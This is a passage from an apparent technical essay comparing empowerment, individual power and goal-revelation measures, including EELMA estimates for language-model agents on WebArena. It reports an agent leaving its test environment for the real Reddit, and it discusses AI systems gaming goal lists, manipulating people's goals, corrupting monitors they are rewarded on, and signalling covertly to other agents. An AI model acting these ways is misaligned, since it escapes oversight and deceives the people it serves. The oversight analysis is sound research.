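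This example depends on the reward scaling, since the variance is 2 for the first agent and 3 for the second. With equal variances of 1, the first agent does slightly better, by 0.56 to 0.55. But if the second agent hits its target 80% of the time, it gets 0.59 and still has only 0.66 bits of empowerment, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the unequal variances.

The guarantee fails in continuous spaces if nearby states have similar rewards. Suppose an agent can send a robot to any of 1,024 distinct points, all within a millimetre of one spot. At γ = 0.9, this gives the agent 9 bits of empowerment. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the policies' expected rewards differ by less than 0.002. With infinitely many points in the same area, empowerment is infinite, and the expected rewards still differ by less than 0.002.

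The guarantee can also fail in a discrete world if rewards vary more in some respects than in others. It shrinks with the variance of the reward in its least variable direction, and Ji and colleagues construct cases where J is zero no matter how large the empowerment is. One such case is the agent at Panel C whose 8 bits of empowerment come from switching lamps, if only the panel's outcome affects the reward.

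## Whether many uncertain options outweigh a few certain ones

None of these theorems ranks Panel A, with its two certain outcomes, against Panel B, with four that each have an even chance. If someone else picks a target outcome at random, the agent hits it half the time on either panel. With Panel A, the agent knows whether it will succeed as soon as it hears the target, while with Panel B it has an even chance whatever the target is.

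The disagreement can arise only when there is noise. Without noise, an agent can reach with certainty any next state it can reach at all, so the number of possible next states equals the number of certain ones.

### Degree-ℓ empowerment

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, define a person's sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. They imagine an agent that knows how its environment works but doesn't know its goal. At some point it learns of a randomly chosen goal state and has one step to reach it. The agent must choose which state to wait in until then.

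Whether many uncertain options outweigh a few certain ones depends on what the agent maximises. Let $p_{\max}(s')$ be the highest probability that any of its actions gives to the next state $s'$.

- An agent that wants the best chance of a guaranteed reward should count the states it can certainly reach, those with $p_{\max}=1$.
- An agent that wants the best chance of having any hope at all should count the states it can possibly reach, those with $p_{\max}>0$.
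- An agent that wants the highest expected reward should add up $p_{\max}$ over all the states.

Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the last option amounts to counting distinct actions. If no two actions share an outcome, each adds 1 to the total. If all the actions have the same effect, together they add 1. Panel C's four buttons therefore count as one action, and Panel B's four overlapping buttons count as two.

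Degree-ℓ empowerment covers all three cases. It takes the best-case probability of each next state, adjusts it by a degree ℓ, and averages over the states. A plain sum of powers shows how the degree works:

$$E_\ell=\sum_{s'}p_{\max}(s')^{\ell}.$$

When ℓ is close to 0, any state the agent has some chance of reaching counts for nearly 1. When ℓ is very large, the agent gets credit only for states it is certain to reach. The scores for each panel are below.

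| Degree | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 1/2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| ℓ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ℓ = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

The degree ℓ determines how many uncertain outcomes are worth one certain outcome. If each uncertain outcome has a one-in-ten chance, it takes about three at ℓ = 1/2, ten at ℓ = 1 and a hundred at ℓ = 2. To match Panel A, Panel B's buttons would have to work 25% of the time at ℓ = 1/2, 50% at ℓ = 1 and 71% at ℓ = 2. They would work 25% of the time even if they made no difference.

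According to Modirshanechi and colleagues, each earlier measure of control captures only one of the three ideas, and different measures capture different ones. They consider the number of actions, Klyubin's empowerment, and maximum outcome entropy, which is the greatest uncertainty an agent can create about the next state. On the panels, maximum outcome entropy behaves like possible reach. It equals the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, which is 1 bit on Panel A and 2 bits on the other two.

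Empowerment is harder to classify. It ranks Panel A first, as certain reach does, but it also gives 1 bit to the machine with two buttons that each produce one of a million outcomes at random, where the agent can reach nothing for certain. That 1 bit is the base-2 logarithm of the machine's plain sum at ℓ = 1, which is 2, so in this case empowerment reflects the number of distinct actions.

### Choosing a room for collecting gold

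Modirshanechi and colleagues tested their measure on 71 people with a gold-collecting game. Each room was a three-by-three grid, and a coin appeared at random in one of the outer squares. Some rooms had more actions than others, and some actions had several possible endpoints. Participants made 132 choices between two rooms, each time picking the one they would prefer for collecting gold. They knew that the experimenter would pick the best action available, so their own skill didn't matter. The study used 12 rooms, designed so that the choices would distinguish a preference for certainty from a preference for possibility.

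| Account that best fitted a person's choices | People |
|---|---|
| Degree-ℓ empowerment with ℓ below 1 | 32 |
| Degree-ℓ empowerment with ℓ above 1 | 18 |
| Degree-ℓ empowerment with ℓ = 1 | 0 |
| The plain number of actions | 17 |
| A separate value for each room | 4 |

Degree-ℓ empowerment predicted more than 80% of choices for the 50 people it fitted best. About two thirds of these people favoured possible reach and one third favoured certain reach.

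Surprisingly, nobody had ℓ = 1, the degree that gives the best chance of getting the coin. Suppose one room lets the player reach two of the eight outer squares for certain, and another lets them reach four half the time. The player gets the coin a quarter of the time in either room. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain a preference between them, since the result is always one coin or none. Someone who consistently prefers the first room may like to know whether they can get the coin as soon as it appears, while someone who prefers the second may like to have a chance every time.

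People may also overweight or underweight probabilities. Heitzig and Potham note that their formula for individual power resembles rank-dependent utility, a theory of choice in which people act on a transformed probability, here $p^{\zeta}$, instead of p. A person would treat a 50% chance like a 71% chance if the exponent were 1/2, and like a 25% chance if it were 2.

Another reason not to read the choices as judgements of influence is that 17 people counted actions. Anyone who did this strictly would rate Panel C as highly as Panel B, even though Panel C's buttons do nothing.

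Participants also answered 32 survey questions, some about their locus of control (whether they think that they or outside forces determine what happens to them) and others about how well they tolerate uncertainty. A statistical summary reduced the answers to a few dimensions, one of which accounted for 11% of the variation in the answers and correlated with the logarithm of ℓ (ρ = 0.45, p = 0.002). People who reported more control over their own lives tended to have a lower ℓ, though Modirshanechi and colleagues say they need more data to examine this link in depth. *An integrative framework for the human sense of control* reports that the measure predicted people's preferences in two experiments, in which they prepared either to seek rewards or to avoid punishments.

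### An axiom that requires certainty to count for more

When there is only one press, the person is fully rational and each goal is a single outcome, individual power is the logarithm of the plain sum above, with ζ in place of ℓ. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1, but most of the 50 participants had exponents below 1.

The requirement comes from their reliability axiom, under which moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises a person's power. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of attaining one goal and a 60% chance of attaining another, and the chances change to 30% and 70%. The sum of the squares rises from 0.52 to 0.58, as the axiom requires, but the sum of the square roots falls from 1.41 to 1.38, which violates the axiom.

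This reverses the Pigou–Dalton principle of welfare economics, which counts a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham apply the ordinary principle when they aggregate power across people. Their objective therefore favours an even spread of power across people but an uneven spread of each person's capability across goals.

Their proof shows that without this axiom, the other six still lead to the logarithm of a sum of powers, but they allow any exponent above zero, including 1/2.

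To motivate the axiom, Heitzig and Potham suggest that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. This example is ambiguous. If both coins decide between the same two outcomes, every positive exponent gives that ranking, so it doesn't depend on the axiom. If the coins decide between four different outcomes, two for each coin, the choice is the same as on Panel B, so the example assumes the answer to the disputed case.

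Heitzig and Potham also argue for setting ζ to 2. Suppose there are k outcomes, each of them a goal. A person who can bring about any outcome with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If every outcome has probability 1/k whatever the person does, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. They suggest treating the second case as one where "nature" has all the power, so its value should be as far below zero as the value for full control is above zero, which is true only when ζ = 2.

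Under the same formula, the intuition that all powerless agents should score alike requires a different exponent, ζ = 1. The panel where every button gives outcome 1 scores 0 bits at every exponent, so Panel C should score 0 bits too. Its score is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which is zero only when ζ = 1. At lower exponents, noise that the agent cannot influence raises its score, and Panel C ties with Panel A at ζ = 1/2 and beats it below that. At higher exponents, the same noise lowers the score. An exponent of 1 also ranks Panels A and B equally.

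People can plan better in predictable surroundings, and Heitzig and Potham use this to explain why an AI system guided by their measure would make binding commitments. The same reasoning could be used to defend a higher exponent, but better planning already raises a person's chance of reaching each goal, so a higher exponent rewards predictability a second time.

### Feeling in control and having power

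The experiment concerned how people feel about their options, which can differ from what those options allow. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* describes the controllability of an environment as the extent to which our actions achieve the outcomes we want quickly, reliably and with few resources. It contrasts this with perceived controllability, which depends partly on whom or what people hold responsible for their successes and failures.

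Degree-ℓ empowerment models people's perception of their power, but participants said where they would rather collect gold, not which room gave them more power. The survey result also suggests that ℓ describes the person more than the room, since the same squares are available whether or not the person believes in luck. Similarly, *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* links people's desire for choice to their attitude to risk as well as to how controllable their environment is.

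So the experiment can't refute an axiom about what power is, but it does weaken the case for the axiom insofar as that case rests on intuition, because many people leaned the other way in a closely related choice. A more direct test would be to ask people about pairs of rooms with equal chances of gold: which room gives them more control and, separately, which they would rather be in.

Even if most people turned out to have an exponent below 1, there would be a practical reason not to build such an exponent into an assistant. In Heitzig and Potham's menu example, lowering the exponent ζ from 2 to 1.5 raises the best menu length from about 19 items to about 38. At an exponent of 1 or less, the person's power keeps rising as the menu grows, so an assistant that maximised it would keep adding items however often the person picked the wrong one.

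### Choosing an exponent for a purpose

The square of a probability is the chance that two independent attempts both succeed, so an exponent of 2 suits an agent whose plans need the same outcome twice, such as a delivery robot that has to get through an unreliable door on the way in and again on the way out. An exponent of 1 suits an agent that gets one attempt at a randomly drawn goal and cares only about its chance of success.

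Possible reach may appeal to people partly because they imagine a second chance. If the agent at Panel B can press again when the first press fails, its chance of getting any chosen outcome rises from 50% to 75%. With an exponent of 2, the sum is then 4 × 0.75² = 2.25, which is higher than Panel A's. Including the second press in the model is better than lowering the exponent, because a lower exponent would also favour possible reach for agents that get only one try.

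When the goal is to guard against a rare catastrophe, the better panel depends on how likely and how harmful each emergency is, and no choice of exponent can account for this. Suppose four kinds of emergency can occur, each requiring a different one of the four outcomes. If all four are equally likely and equally harmful, an operator fails half the time at either panel, and the average harm is the same. But if the emergency that requires outcome 3 would be far worse than the others, Panel B is clearly better, since Panel A can never produce outcome 3. If the worst emergency requires outcome 1, Panel A is better.

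It also matters whether the agent is meant to prevent the catastrophe or might cause it. An exponent above 1 is cautious when measuring the power of people who need protection, because outcomes they are unlikely to achieve add little to their score, but it is incautious when measuring what an untrusted agent could do. If such an agent has a 0.1% chance of bringing about each of a thousand harmful states, those states add only 0.001 to its score at an exponent of 2, compared with 1 at an exponent of 1. Yet if the agent tries for one of them every day, with an independent 0.1% chance each time, it has a 31% chance of succeeding at least once within a year.

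Lowering the exponent doesn't solve this, because a single dangerous state can still have little effect on the sum when there are many harmless ones. An agent that can reliably do a hundred harmless things scores 100. If it loses one of them and gains a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, its score falls at every positive exponent, although it has become more dangerous. For a catastrophe that someone can name in advance, the highest probability of causing it that the agent can achieve over the whole period is a better guide to the danger than any total.

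## Whether influence can be measured without naming goals

How much certainty is worth matters only when there is noise, but a second disagreement arises even without noise. Individual power combines a person's chances of attaining each of many possible goals, so it requires a list of those goals, while empowerment does not. Defenders of empowerment value this because nobody has to guess what the agent wants. Critics object that empowerment counts influence over things that matter to no goal.

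Salge and colleagues argue for neutrality by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open and have never compared how their lives might go with and without one. They seem to value being prepared, which Salge and colleagues propose to measure with empowerment. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 forum post by Jacob Cannell, similarly argues that almost everyone would like more wealth, health and power because these help with nearly any long-term goal.

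Neutrality about goals also has practical uses. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) uses empowerment to give robots rough equivalents of Asimov's laws without first teaching them human language and conventions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies empowerment to language model agents because writing large sets of test tasks takes a lot of work and some settings have no task rewards.

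### How finely to divide the world

Counting the results an agent can bring about requires deciding which results count as different. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The page ends up the same either way, but what the reader sees and feels while turning it is different. The paper counts only the differences that the agent's own sensors register.

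This rule settles the description for a given agent, but it doesn't ensure that the differences matter. If an animal living in total darkness can produce a flash that its eyes can see, it has higher empowerment if it keeps both the eyes and the flash. Klyubin and colleagues point out that this holds whether or not the flash is useful in the ordinary sense.

Splitting one state into many always raises the count of reachable states, but its effect on other measures depends on whether the agent controls the new detail. Suppose outcome 1 on Panel A turns on a lamp, and someone starts recording which of eight colours the light is. The colour may be random, or the agent may have extra buttons to choose it.

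| | Colour not recorded | Colour is random | Agent chooses the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3.17 bits |
| Individual power, if every state is a goal (ζ = 2) | 1 bit | 0.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Individual power, if the goals are "lamp on" and "outcome 2" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Random colours correctly leave empowerment unchanged. Individual power falls when every state is a goal, because the agent can no longer be sure of getting any particular colour. If the agent can choose the colour, both measures show a large gain in influence, even if nobody cares about the colour. Only the last row stays the same in every case, because the two broad goals fix the description in advance.

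*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023) uses this problem to show how someone could game a count of states by offering a person astronomically many ways to rearrange the grains of sand in a desert, or a million new ways to make themselves suffer. The paper instead proposes an average, like POWER, over the utility functions the person might turn out to have.

The paper illustrates the difference with a puzzle in which a helper pushes a box out of a corner for a person who can't. If the box goes into a large room, the person can later move it to any of eight places. If it goes into a corridor, the person can move it to only two or three places, but these include the ones where the person needs it. A helper that counts options therefore makes the wrong choice and pushes the box into the room.

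Dividing text into states is harder still, because two messages can use different words and mean the same thing. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* uses a pretrained model to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content. The choice of that model also affects which differences between texts count.

### What a trajectory reveals about a goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment and individual power through a third quantity, which they call goal revelation. A person pursues one of N goals for a fixed number of steps, alongside a robot that doesn't know which goal it is. An observer who initially considers all N goals equally likely watches the trajectory, meaning the sequence of states. Goal revelation is the average number of bits that the observer learns about the goal:

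$$\text{Rev}=I(G;\xi)=H(G)-H(G\mid\xi),$$

where G is the goal and ξ is the trajectory. If there are four rooms and the person always walks straight to the one they want, revelation is 2 bits, the most that four goals allow. If they act in the same way whatever their goal, it is zero.

Revelation can fall short of its maximum because different goals lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours lead to trajectories that the observer can't tell apart. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, the trajectory can reveal at most one bit about the goal, however well the person carries out their plans.

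### From individual power to empowerment

The main theorem of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues puts these quantities in order:

$$B\;\le\;I(G;\xi)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}.$$

The third quantity is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, and the last is closed-loop empowerment for whole trajectories. The floor B comes from individual power I:

$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1),\qquad e=1-\frac{2^{I}}{N}.$$

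Here h(e) is the entropy of a two-outcome gamble with probabilities e and 1 − e, and B is zero if e is above (N − 1)/N. B rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the person can attain every goal with certainty.

1. Suppose no trajectory satisfies two goals, and let the observer guess whichever goal the trajectory satisfies. The guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, and the average success rate is at least $2^I/N$. Fano's inequality then gives the floor, as it did for reliably reachable states.
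2. The environment and the robot don't respond to the goal itself, so the goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions. Massey proved that a message sent through a channel with feedback can't convey more than the directed information from inputs to outputs. Here the message is the goal and the inputs are the actions.
3. Empowerment in this form is a maximum over all behaviours, including the person's actual one, so it can't be smaller.

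The second step needs Massey's result because the usual rule, that processing a signal can't add information, doesn't apply when the person reacts to the states. The rule requires that the trajectory reveal nothing more about the goal once the actions are known. Suppose the states are pure noise, and the person's only action is to report whether the first state matched their goal. The trajectory alone reveals nothing about the goal, but an observer who knows the report can learn something about the goal from the trajectory.

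Directed information exceeds revelation only if the person's behaviour is partly random. Someone who never randomises reveals every bit their actions send into the world and needs at most log₂ N bits to pursue their goals. Any further capacity goes unused.

The button panels satisfy the theorem if the four outcomes are the goals and ζ = 1. If a rational person presses button 1 on Panel A whenever their goal is out of reach, the values in bits are as follows.

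| | Floor from individual power | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.21 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Panel B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Panel C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Panels A and B have the same floor because the average chance of success is one half on both. On Panel A, the observer sees outcome 1 for three of the four goals, and so learns less from the trajectory than the panel's capacity would allow.

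### Nine bits and no goal attained

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can attain any of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person has three steps and is in a hub that leads to four rooms, each of which is a goal. There is also a board of seven switches that no goal depends on. A robot can either make the switches work and block the way to the rooms, or open the way and freeze the switches.

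When the switches work, the person can flip any one of the seven or wait at each step. These eight options give 3 bits per step, or 9 bits over the three steps. When the rooms are open, the person can enter one of the four at step 1, 2 or 3, or never enter any. That makes 13 possible trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

| | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
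| Switches work, rooms blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Rooms open, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore block every room. Adding switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large. The person could use the switches to signal which room they wanted, raising revelation to as much as 2 bits, but they would still be stuck in the hub.

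The ranking holds even if we count only final states instead of whole trajectories. The person can leave the board in 64 patterns (6 bits) but can end up in only five places (2.32 bits). If the sensor records only the person's location, the switches contribute 0 bits and the ranking reverses, but choosing that sensor is again a judgement about what matters.

The agent has many distinguishable options but gains almost nothing by choosing among them, as with the 1,024 points within a millimetre of one spot.

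### The scrambled interface

High revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose an interface has two buttons, one for each of two goals. Each button achieves its goal 90% of the time and otherwise leads to a failure that looks the same for both. An observer learns the goal 90% of the time and learns nothing otherwise, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

Suppose someone swaps the wires and the person keeps pressing the same buttons. The observer can learn just as much as before, because each result still corresponds to one goal, but the person always gets either the wrong result or the failure.

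| | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Swapped wiring | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

The same is true of any rewiring that assigns every goal the wrong result. So no formula based on revelation alone can guarantee a minimum chance of success. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with an earlier version of this point, that randomly rearranging the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change how much information the commands carry about the results.

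The example assumes the person doesn't adapt. Someone who noticed the swap would press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. Individual power can capture this recovery if its model of the person includes learning. The failure is more serious for an interface that has many controls or that someone can use only once.

Scrambling also does no harm when an agent invents its own goals. In research on skill discovery, an agent learns a set of distinct behaviours and labels them arbitrarily, so swapping the labels changes nothing. Scrambling becomes a problem when an assistant applies the same formula to another person's goals, because that person wants to achieve them and not just reveal them.

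### How often the measures agree

Both failures come from environments built to produce them, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Each state was like a panel with eight buttons and five outcomes, and chance determined how likely each button was to produce each outcome. All five outcomes were goals, and the simulated person always pressed the best button for their goal.

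The predicted order held in every state. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Noise in the outcomes hid 1.69 bits of this on average, and goals that shared a best button hid another 0.14 bits.

The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in 57.8% of environments. The state with the highest revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for revelation.

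This close relationship may not carry over to real environments. The simulation had no scrambled wiring, and it had no irrelevant switches because every outcome was a goal. Even so, the rank correlation between empowerment and revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with four buttons and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve buttons and eight outcomes.

### Measuring from records of use

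The floor B requires goals that can't both be satisfied. When they can be, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first goal the person reaches, but this treats a useful detour through another goal as a failure. B also depends on how well the person would do at goals they may never have pursued, which we can't learn from records of past use.

Their second bound, the satisfaction floor, allows goals to overlap and needs only two statistics. Efficacy, written $\bar P$, is how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing. Specificity, written $\bar K$, is the average number of goals that a trajectory satisfies, whether or not anyone intended them. If there are N goals, a randomly chosen goal is satisfied by chance at the rate $q=\bar K/N$. The bound compares this rate with the efficacy:

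$$\text{Rev}\;\ge\;\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{q}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}.$$

The proof keeps only one fact the observer could learn from the trajectory, which is whether the trajectory satisfied the goal. Discarding the rest can't increase the information, so the information in that fact is a lower bound on the information in the whole trajectory.

Suppose a service has ten possible goals, and each session satisfies two of them on average, so q is 0.2. If people achieve their intended goal in 80% of sessions, the floor is 1.2 bits. At 50% it is 0.32 bits, and at 20%, the chance rate, it is zero. If people never achieve their intended goal, the floor is 0.32 bits again, because outcomes that systematically miss people's goals still carry information about those goals.

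The floor alone therefore can't distinguish a service that works half the time from one that never works. Anyone using the floor must also check whether efficacy is above chance. Efficacy more directly measures whether people still get what they want, and comparing it with chance helps mainly by removing credit for goals that would have been satisfied anyway.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the floor to monitor deployed systems, not to reward them, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. A system rewarded for high efficacy could, for instance, push people towards easy goals or persuade them to report success. The floor would then rise even if people had become less able to get what they originally wanted.

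It has other limits even as a monitor:

- Someone has to record which goal each person was pursuing and whether they achieved it.
- The result depends on the list of goals and on how the record is divided into sessions.
- The proof assumes that people pursue all the goals equally often, which is unlikely in ordinary use.
- Each person has one goal per session, and the session must be long enough to show whether they achieved it. A goal such as never losing access to an account doesn't fit.
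- People may stop pursuing a goal that has become too difficult. Their failures then disappear from the record, and efficacy may rise.

### When irrelevant influence should count

These results are a strong argument against using empowerment alone to decide how to help someone. They are a weaker argument against using it to measure what an untrusted agent could do, because an overseer who doesn't know the agent's goals also doesn't know which kinds of influence are irrelevant to those goals. Even if nobody cares how the seven switches are set, an agent that can leave 64 patterns on the board can pass a message to another agent that reads it, and a list of the four rooms would not include this ability.

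Oberman likewise counts an AI adviser's ability to destroy things as power, even though few people would list destruction among their goals.

A list of goals can also be wrong in a way that suits whoever wrote it. Suppose someone adds seven goals to the four rooms, one for turning on each switch. The person can then attain seven goals for certain when the switches work, which gives an individual power of 2.81 bits, and four when the rooms are open, which gives 2 bits. Blocking the rooms therefore now scores higher on this measure too. Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that choosing a set of goals invites "misspecification and manipulation". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising people's ability to attain goals can game the choice of goals, and they study this problem in a companion manuscript.

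An AI system might also make its own task easier by influencing which goals people come to have. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* considers this problem and suggests, as one safeguard, limiting how fast the estimate of people's goals can change, for example to a certain number of bits per year. The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* doubts that there is a principled line between good advice and manipulation, since even telling someone a fact can change what they want.

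Empowerment avoids this weakness because its value doesn't depend on anyone's goals. For the same reason, it can't detect manipulation, which can change what a person wants while leaving them as many options as before. A list of goals fixed in advance can't detect it either. A list that tracks people's current wishes will reflect the change, but the resulting score may improve if the new wishes are easier to satisfy.

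Some comparisons need no list of goals, because one situation offers every future that the other does and more. Opening the rooms without freezing the switches would be such an improvement. In the robot's actual choice, each option allows something that the other rules out, so preferring one means deciding whether the rooms matter more than the switches.

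## What an overseer can learn from an agent's behaviour

Someone deciding how closely to supervise an AI agent rarely has a full model of its surroundings or a list of its goals. Usually they have only a record of what it did. This leads to a third disagreement, about whether to measure what an agent could do or what it does. Most of the measures so far describe what it could do. Behaviour is easier to observe, but an overseer may learn little from it about the agent's influence.

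### Potential and effective empowerment

An agent's effective empowerment can be far below its potential empowerment, which is the capacity of its channel, as with the goalkeeper who always stands still. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that potential empowerment depends only on the agent's situation, while effective empowerment also depends on its behaviour.

An agent that always presses button 1 on Panel A has 0 bits of effective empowerment. It would also have 0 bits on a panel where every button gives outcome 1, and the record of presses and outcomes would be identical. If the agent pressed button 2 once in every hundred presses, its effective empowerment on Panel A would be 0.08 bits, compared with a potential empowerment of 1 bit.

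Potential empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the agent could behave, so the effective empowerment an overseer observes is a lower bound on it. The overseer can sometimes calculate a higher bound from the same record. When someone keeps the lever from the earlier example up nine times in ten, their effective empowerment is only 0.21 bits, but the overseer can also see that the lamp follows the lever 90% of the time and use that to calculate the full capacity of 0.53 bits. This calculation covers only actions that appear in the record, so it leaves out whatever an unpressed button might do.

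Even the floor can be wrong if the agent saw something that the record leaves out. Suppose a light on Panel C shows which outcome is coming next, and the agent always presses the button with that number. If the record omits the light, the overseer will measure 2 bits of information shared between the buttons and outcomes, although the buttons do nothing. To rule this out, the overseer has to record everything the agent knew about its surroundings or choose some of the actions for it.

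### What the agent believes it can do

An agent's own estimate of its influence may be wrong. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call empowerment "objective" when computed from the true probabilities of each result, and "subjective" when computed from the agent's beliefs about them. Someone who thinks that Panel C works like Panel A has 1 bit of subjective empowerment but 0 bits of objective empowerment. A prisoner who doesn't know that the door is unlocked has less subjective empowerment than objective empowerment.

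Wilson and colleagues illustrate their terms with a maze in which cheese lies on one side and an electric shock on the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once the agent enters either side, it cannot leave.

| Situation | Subjective potential empowerment |
|---|---|
| Before visiting the cue | 1 bit |
| After visiting the cue | 1.58 bits |
| In a trap | 0 bits |

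Before the agent visits the cue, going left and going right each offer an even chance of cheese or a shock, so they count as one option and visiting the cue counts as a second. Afterwards, all three actions have different, predictable results, which gives an empowerment of 1.58 bits. The increase comes only from the agent's new information, since the cue changes nothing in the maze. An overseer who can see the cheese and forgets that the agent can't would calculate 1.58 bits from the start.

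An agent that likes cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its effective empowerment (which Wilson and colleagues call "actual") is zero throughout. They compare the agent to a footballer in front of an open goal, who could send the ball almost anywhere but has only one option worth taking. They would like to measure what an agent can do given both its beliefs and its preferences, but they have no working definition of this.

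Subjective empowerment may be the better guide to what an agent will try next, since the prisoner won't push a door they believe is locked. Objective empowerment is safer for deciding what to guard against, because an agent's beliefs can change quickly, as they do in the maze after one look at the cue.

### Estimating effective empowerment from text

Counting how often each action leads to each state is impractical for agents that read and write text, because almost every web page or message is different. EELMA, an algorithm for estimating the effective empowerment of language model agents, replaces counting with a prediction task.

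1. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers.
2. For each moment in the record, EELMA picks a later state from the same run. Nearer states are more likely choices, as with discounting.
3. A network learns to pick out this state from a batch of states taken from other moments. It does so once using only the current state, and once using the current state and the action.
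4. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action helps to predict the future. The average difference is the estimate of effective empowerment.

The developers compared EELMA's estimates with values from direct counting in two text games (a grid with movable boxes and the Tower of Hanoi). The typical error was 0.06 bits per state in the grid and 0.16 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. They then had a language model reword every observation, so that the same position could be described in many ways. In the grid, EELMA's average estimate was still close, at 0.155 bits against a true value of 0.134.

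The results for the reworded puzzle are harder to interpret. One comparison gives a root-mean-square error of 0.13 bits. In another, the average estimate is 0.025 bits and the true value is 0.295, a difference of 0.27 bits. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the error in the average over the same states, so the two comparisons must have used different states or weighted them differently.

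The developers also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate the empowerment of each state. Its ratings were 10 to 25 times too high. However, the prompt set a scale of 0 to 10 and included 3.25 and 4.80 as examples of good scores, so the test is weak evidence of whether the model could estimate empowerment in bits.

### Empowerment and task performance

EELMA's developers tested effective empowerment as a sign of general ability on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents do tasks on copies of real websites. In three of its four domains, models with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth domain, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page.

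Each domain had only four models, so these correlations are fragile. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39, which could easily arise by chance in a sample that small, but simpler measures, such as the number of different pages an agent visited, had correlations no higher than 0.16.

The results for three of the models on the copy of Reddit show how the ranking can fail.

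| Model | Tasks completed | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.71 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.42 bits |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.39 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest empowerment. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did poorly on the tasks, but its empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test site for outside pages, most often on the real Reddit. The developers treat this as a distortion because it inflated the empowerment score without helping with the task. An overseer might see it as the most important finding in the table, since the agent left the environment it was meant to stay in.

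Useless activity can also raise the empowerment score. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones on airline tasks, as expected. On retail tasks, where every model failed more than 90% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented tools that didn't exist, and the resulting variety of error messages counted as influence.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. It isn't clear that the relationship would hold for agents that usually succeed. In the text games, each run had a randomly chosen goal, and a competent agent does different things for different goals. On a panel with four buttons that all work perfectly, an agent that receives four different assignments equally often and always presses the right button sends 2 bits if the record leaves out the assignment. With only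 one assignment, it would send 0 bits despite being just as competent.

Measured empowerment also depends on how the agent runs. When the developers removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, even though the boxes, available moves and underlying model stayed the same. An overseer who had tested only the version without the instruction would have wrongly concluded that the agent had almost no influence, when adding one line to the prompt would have increased it.

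### The log-in study

Most of the tests above score whole runs, but an overseer may also want to know which actions within a run matter. EELMA's developers changed the WebArena shop so that agents had to log in as an administrator before doing their tasks. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and in none of 20 runs without that memory. GPT-4o-mini failed to log in during any of its 182 runs.

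EELMA scored typing a valid username or password at 0.365 bits on average, and typing an invalid one at −0.127 bits. The evidence comes mostly from passwords, because the difference for usernames could have been due to chance. EELMA thus identified a step that gave the agent much more access, although nobody had specified that logging in was important.

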